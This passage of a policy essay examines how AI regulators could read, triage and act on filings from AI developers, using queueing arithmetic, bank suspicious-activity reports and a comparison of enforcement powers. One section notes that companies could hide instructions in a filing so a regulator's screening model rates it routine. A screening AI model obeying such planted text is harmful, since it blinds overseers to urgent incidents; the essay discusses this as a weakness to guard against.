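In 2012 the engineers Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser calculated how old a receiver's information gets when updates arrive at random and have to wait their turn. Suppose an office can read m filings a month, and r is the share of that capacity in use. If the office reads filings in the order they arrive, the average age of its newest information, in months, is

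(1/m) × (1 + 1/r + r²/(1 − r)).

The 1 in the brackets is the time it takes to read a filing. The 1/r is the average gap between filings, which shrinks as more arrive. The last term is the effect of the backlog, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

The table assumes a 30-day month and an office that can read ten filings a month. The last column is for an office that always switches to the newest filing, even when it hasn't finished an older one. The backlog term then disappears, and the average age is (1/m) × (1 + 1/r).

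| Filings a month | Capacity in use | Average age, read in order | Average age, newest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33 days | 33 days |
| 3 | 30% | 13 days | 13 days |
| 5.3 | 53% | 10 days | 9 days |
| 8 | 80% | 16 days | 7 days |
| 9 | 90% | 31 days | 6 days |
| 9.5 | 95% | 60 days | 6 days |

With one filing a month, the regulator's information is old because filings arrive so rarely. With nine, it is almost as old because each filing waits in a queue. An office that reads filings in order has the freshest information when it is busy only a little over half the time. The idle time lets it catch up after several filings arrive together, though a budget committee might see it as waste. If the office with nine filings a month could read 12 a month instead of ten, the average age of its information would fall from 31 days to 11.

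Applying this to AI companies is only an illustration. The formula is for updates that arrive at random and all concern the same thing, but quarterly summaries arrive on a schedule, and an official learns nothing about Anthropic from a filing by Google. With several companies, the office would have to read the newest filing from each, and its information about each company would be older than the table shows.

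Reading the newest filing first works well for status updates, since an official who has March's figures for computing power rarely needs to finish reading February's. It works badly for incidents, because a report of one break-in doesn't replace a report of another. If filings took up 90 percent of officials' reading capacity, a newer filing would interrupt about 47 percent of them before anyone had finished reading them. An incident report could remain half-read for weeks.

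### Sorting incidents by urgency

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Chen helped write it before he joined the Office of Emergency Services. The report also calls on California to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, which would give the office more to sort.

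In the queue model, sorting filings by urgency could get urgent ones read much sooner while delaying the rest only slightly. Suppose nine filings arrive each month at the office that can read ten, and one of the nine is urgent. If the office reads them in the order they arrive, each takes 30 days on average from arrival to the end of reading. If the urgent filing can interrupt all the others, it takes 3.3 days on average, and the other eight take 33.

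Someone has to recognise the urgent filing on the day it arrives, though. The form could help by requiring short answers on whether the incident is still going on, whether anyone outside the company is affected, and whether the model acted against instructions. An official can read those answers in minutes. Companies might play down an incident to avoid attention or exaggerate it to be safe, so the office would need to compare the answers with the full report later.

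### The experience with banks

Banks have sent governments large numbers of warnings for decades. In the United States, they must report a suspicious transaction to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, usually within 30 days of detecting it. The network received about 4.6 million of these suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023, more than 12,000 a day.

Investigators follow up few of these reports directly. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. Among those that kept records, the median bank had heard back from law enforcement about 4 percent of its reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the database without telling the bank. A report that goes unread for years may still help to convict someone. But that is little help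 to an official who needs to know this month whether a company's research has sped up.

Banks have good reason to report too many transactions. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts modelled a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but loses almost nothing by reporting a harmless one. Raising the fine beyond a certain point gives the authorities less information, because the bank then reports anything doubtful and they can no longer tell which cases it found suspicious. Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

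AI developers have the opposite problem for now. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 sets a high bar for a reportable incident. In an order on September 18, Governor Newsom asked officials how to widen the rule to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the summer's hacks. A vague definition combined with fines as large as those in New York and Illinois could lead developers to file defensively, in the way Takáts described.

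Even a few companies could overload a small office. Five large developers filing quarterly would send California 20 summaries a year. If a wider incident rule brought in another 100 reports, the total would be ten a month. That is the most the office in the example can read, and its backlog would keep growing. A hundred is a reasonable guess, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, although one incident can lead to several notices. A company whose own models draft its reports could send far more with little effort.

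A fee would make little difference to companies this rich. It would be more practical to have them list minor incidents in a monthly table and send separate reports only for serious ones. The office would still get the full record and could look for patterns in the table when it had time.

### Reading is quicker than analysis

Reading the quarterly summaries shouldn't overwhelm regulators. If an official can read one in a day, 20 summaries take 20 working days a year. Two officials who each work 220 days a year have 440 days between them, so reading would take less than 5 percent of their time.

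Analyzing the summaries would take longer than reading them. If it takes 30 working days to check one company's figures against its earlier filings, question its staff and work out what a change means, analyzing all 20 summaries would take 600 working days. Two people who did nothing else could finish the reading and 14 of these analyses in a year. METR took much longer than 30 days to assess Anthropic's pace, and it had better access than an official with a summary would.

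ARI, by contrast, thinks a government can sustain enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously. It expects the constraint to be "one of volume, not competence", so private examiners would take over part of the work if a market for them develops. But that prediction is about continuous examinations in five areas of risk, with government pay rules loosened to attract specialists. An office with one specialist and 20 filings a year is likely to run short of expertise before it runs short of staff time.

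Shared due dates can make the shortage worse. If five companies file on April 30 and the office analyses the filings one at a time, taking 30 days for each, it finishes the last on September 27, long after the next set has arrived. If the companies filed 18 days apart, the average wait would be shorter at first, but the backlog would still grow. Spreading the dates is enough only if each analysis takes 18 days or less. Spreading them also makes companies harder to compare, because their figures describe different dates.

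The office could instead analyse only what has changed. A filing with only a few small changes since the last one might take an hour to review, leaving time to look carefully at a company whose computing figures had doubled. This works only if all the companies use the same measures every time, which a free-form summary doesn't guarantee.

### Letting AI sort the filings

A language model could screen every filing within minutes and flag those that appear urgent for officials to read. Suppose 100 filings arrive each month, two of them urgent, and the model flags 90 percent of the urgent filings and 5 percent of the others. Officials would read about seven filings a month instead of 100, but the model would miss two or three of the 24 urgent filings each year.

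Officials could read a random sample of the filings that the model hadn't flagged. If they read ten a month out of about 93, they would have about a one-in-nine chance of finding any particular filing it had missed. They could use the sample to estimate roughly how often the model fails, but they wouldn't catch most of the failures. They could also add invented filings with known problems to measure its error rate more quickly.

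Banks already rely on automated filters, and their experience is not very encouraging. The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or about one report for every 25 alerts.

AI developers could also defeat a filter more easily than most bank customers can. They could test drafts on their own models until the wording was no longer flagged, or hide instructions in a filing for the regulator's model to rate it as routine. A regulator that used a commercial model would rely on a company it oversees to sort reports about that company and its rivals. Running an open-weight model on government computers would keep the filings confidential, but companies could still tune their wording to get past the filter.

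An ordinary program is safer than AI for checking figures. It can compare this month's share of computing power with last month's and raise an alert if it has changed by more than a set amount, and the wording of the filing cannot affect the result. AI would be more useful for listing what has changed between two long documents, or for finding passages in a risk assessment that contradict the company's public statements. An official can check each of those findings against the text. With only 20 summaries a year, officials have time to read everything themselves and use AI as a second check.

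### What officials may do once they know

An official who understands a filing may still have no power to act on it. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to file, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. If a company followed its framework and truthfully reported that its research was moving four times as fast, neither office could use SB 53 to slow that research.

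In recommendations released on November 18, California officials also asked for the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap "recursive self-improvement". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. Read strictly, a cap defined that way would not cover a company whose research had quadrupled in speed while people still chose its direction. The state would also need new legislation, and CalMatters reported in September that Newsom had raised the idea of a special session.

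ARI's plan has the fastest route to a binding order. Senior officials in offices named by law, advised by technical staff, could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or order particular safeguards. The order would take effect immediately, and a request to a court within the 72-hour limit would keep it in force during a fast-tracked review. The order would lapse if the review took longer than a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it.

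The 72-hour limit is a sensible check on rash action, but it leaves no time for a 30-day analysis, so officials would need most of their evidence before they issued the order. Evidence that research had sped up would probably not be enough, because faster research isn't severe harm in itself. Officials would have to show what the company's new models could do and why its safeguards might fail.

ARI expects that officials would rarely need emergency orders, because each company's framework would already have to state the conditions for stopping. If a company had promised to pause when its models reached a certain level of research skill, officials would only have to show that the models had reached it. If officials and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the dispute. A company could also face stricter reporting duties because of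 an examination's findings.

Such powers could make companies more reluctant to report, despite ARI's protection for truthful disclosures. If a company were ordered to stop its largest training run three days after filing a report, it might see the order as much like a penalty.

IFP proposes that CAISI prepare guidelines, including thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research and the steps to take if a company crosses one. The guidelines would not be binding, and IFP doesn't think current systems justify using them. But officials who had already agreed on a threshold could avoid an argument that might otherwise take weeks.

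The federal government already intervenes without such rules. According to ARI, the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models in August, using criteria it had not specified. Blocking a release can be quick, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model for its own research. It may even free computing power for that research, since the company isn't serving the model to customers.

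The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it made its first binding requests for information that month. Each request sets a deadline for the reply, and the Commission can fine a company that answers falsely or not at all. If the reply isn't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can then require safeguards, or restrict or recall a model on the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no overall time limit for these steps. Restricting sales also would not affect a model that the company doesn't sell.

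| Recipient | Main powers after reading a filing | Could it stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Pass the report to other officials | No |
| California attorney general | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Not under SB 53 |
| CAISI | Test models and advise | No |
| EU AI Office and Commission | Demand information, evaluate, require safeguards, fine | Uncertain |
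| California, if the November recommendations become law | Order a shutdown, cap recursive self-improvement | Yes |
| Federal regulator under ARI's plan | Examine the company, issue an emergency order | Yes, for 72 hours without a court |

### Analysis in the January case

The hypothetical company whose pace quadruples on January 10 makes four days' worth of progress at its old pace during each day of analysis. During a 30-day analysis, it makes 120 days' worth, regardless of the filing deadline. The table compares this with a three-day check for only large changes in the main figures.

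| Report | Filed | 30-day analysis ends | Progress since the change, in days at the old pace | Three-day check ends | Progress since the change, in days at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four business days from confirmation | February 6 | March 8 | 228 | February 9 | 120 |
| Monthly | March 2 | April 1 | 324 | March 5 | 216 |
| Quarterly | April 30 | May 30 | 560 | May 3 | 452 |

A regulator that reviewed a monthly report in three days would know about the change on March 5. One that received an event-triggered report almost a month earlier but took 30 days to review it would finish on March 8.

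The quick check could justify a phone call, a visit from an examiner or a demand for more figures, but not an emergency order or a court case. Officials could demand the figures without waiting for the full analysis. Suppose the company takes two weeks to reply. If officials ask on day 3, the answer arrives on day 17, in time for the full analysis. If they ask on day 30, it arrives on day 44, and while they wait for it the company makes as much progress as it would have made in 56 days at the old pace.
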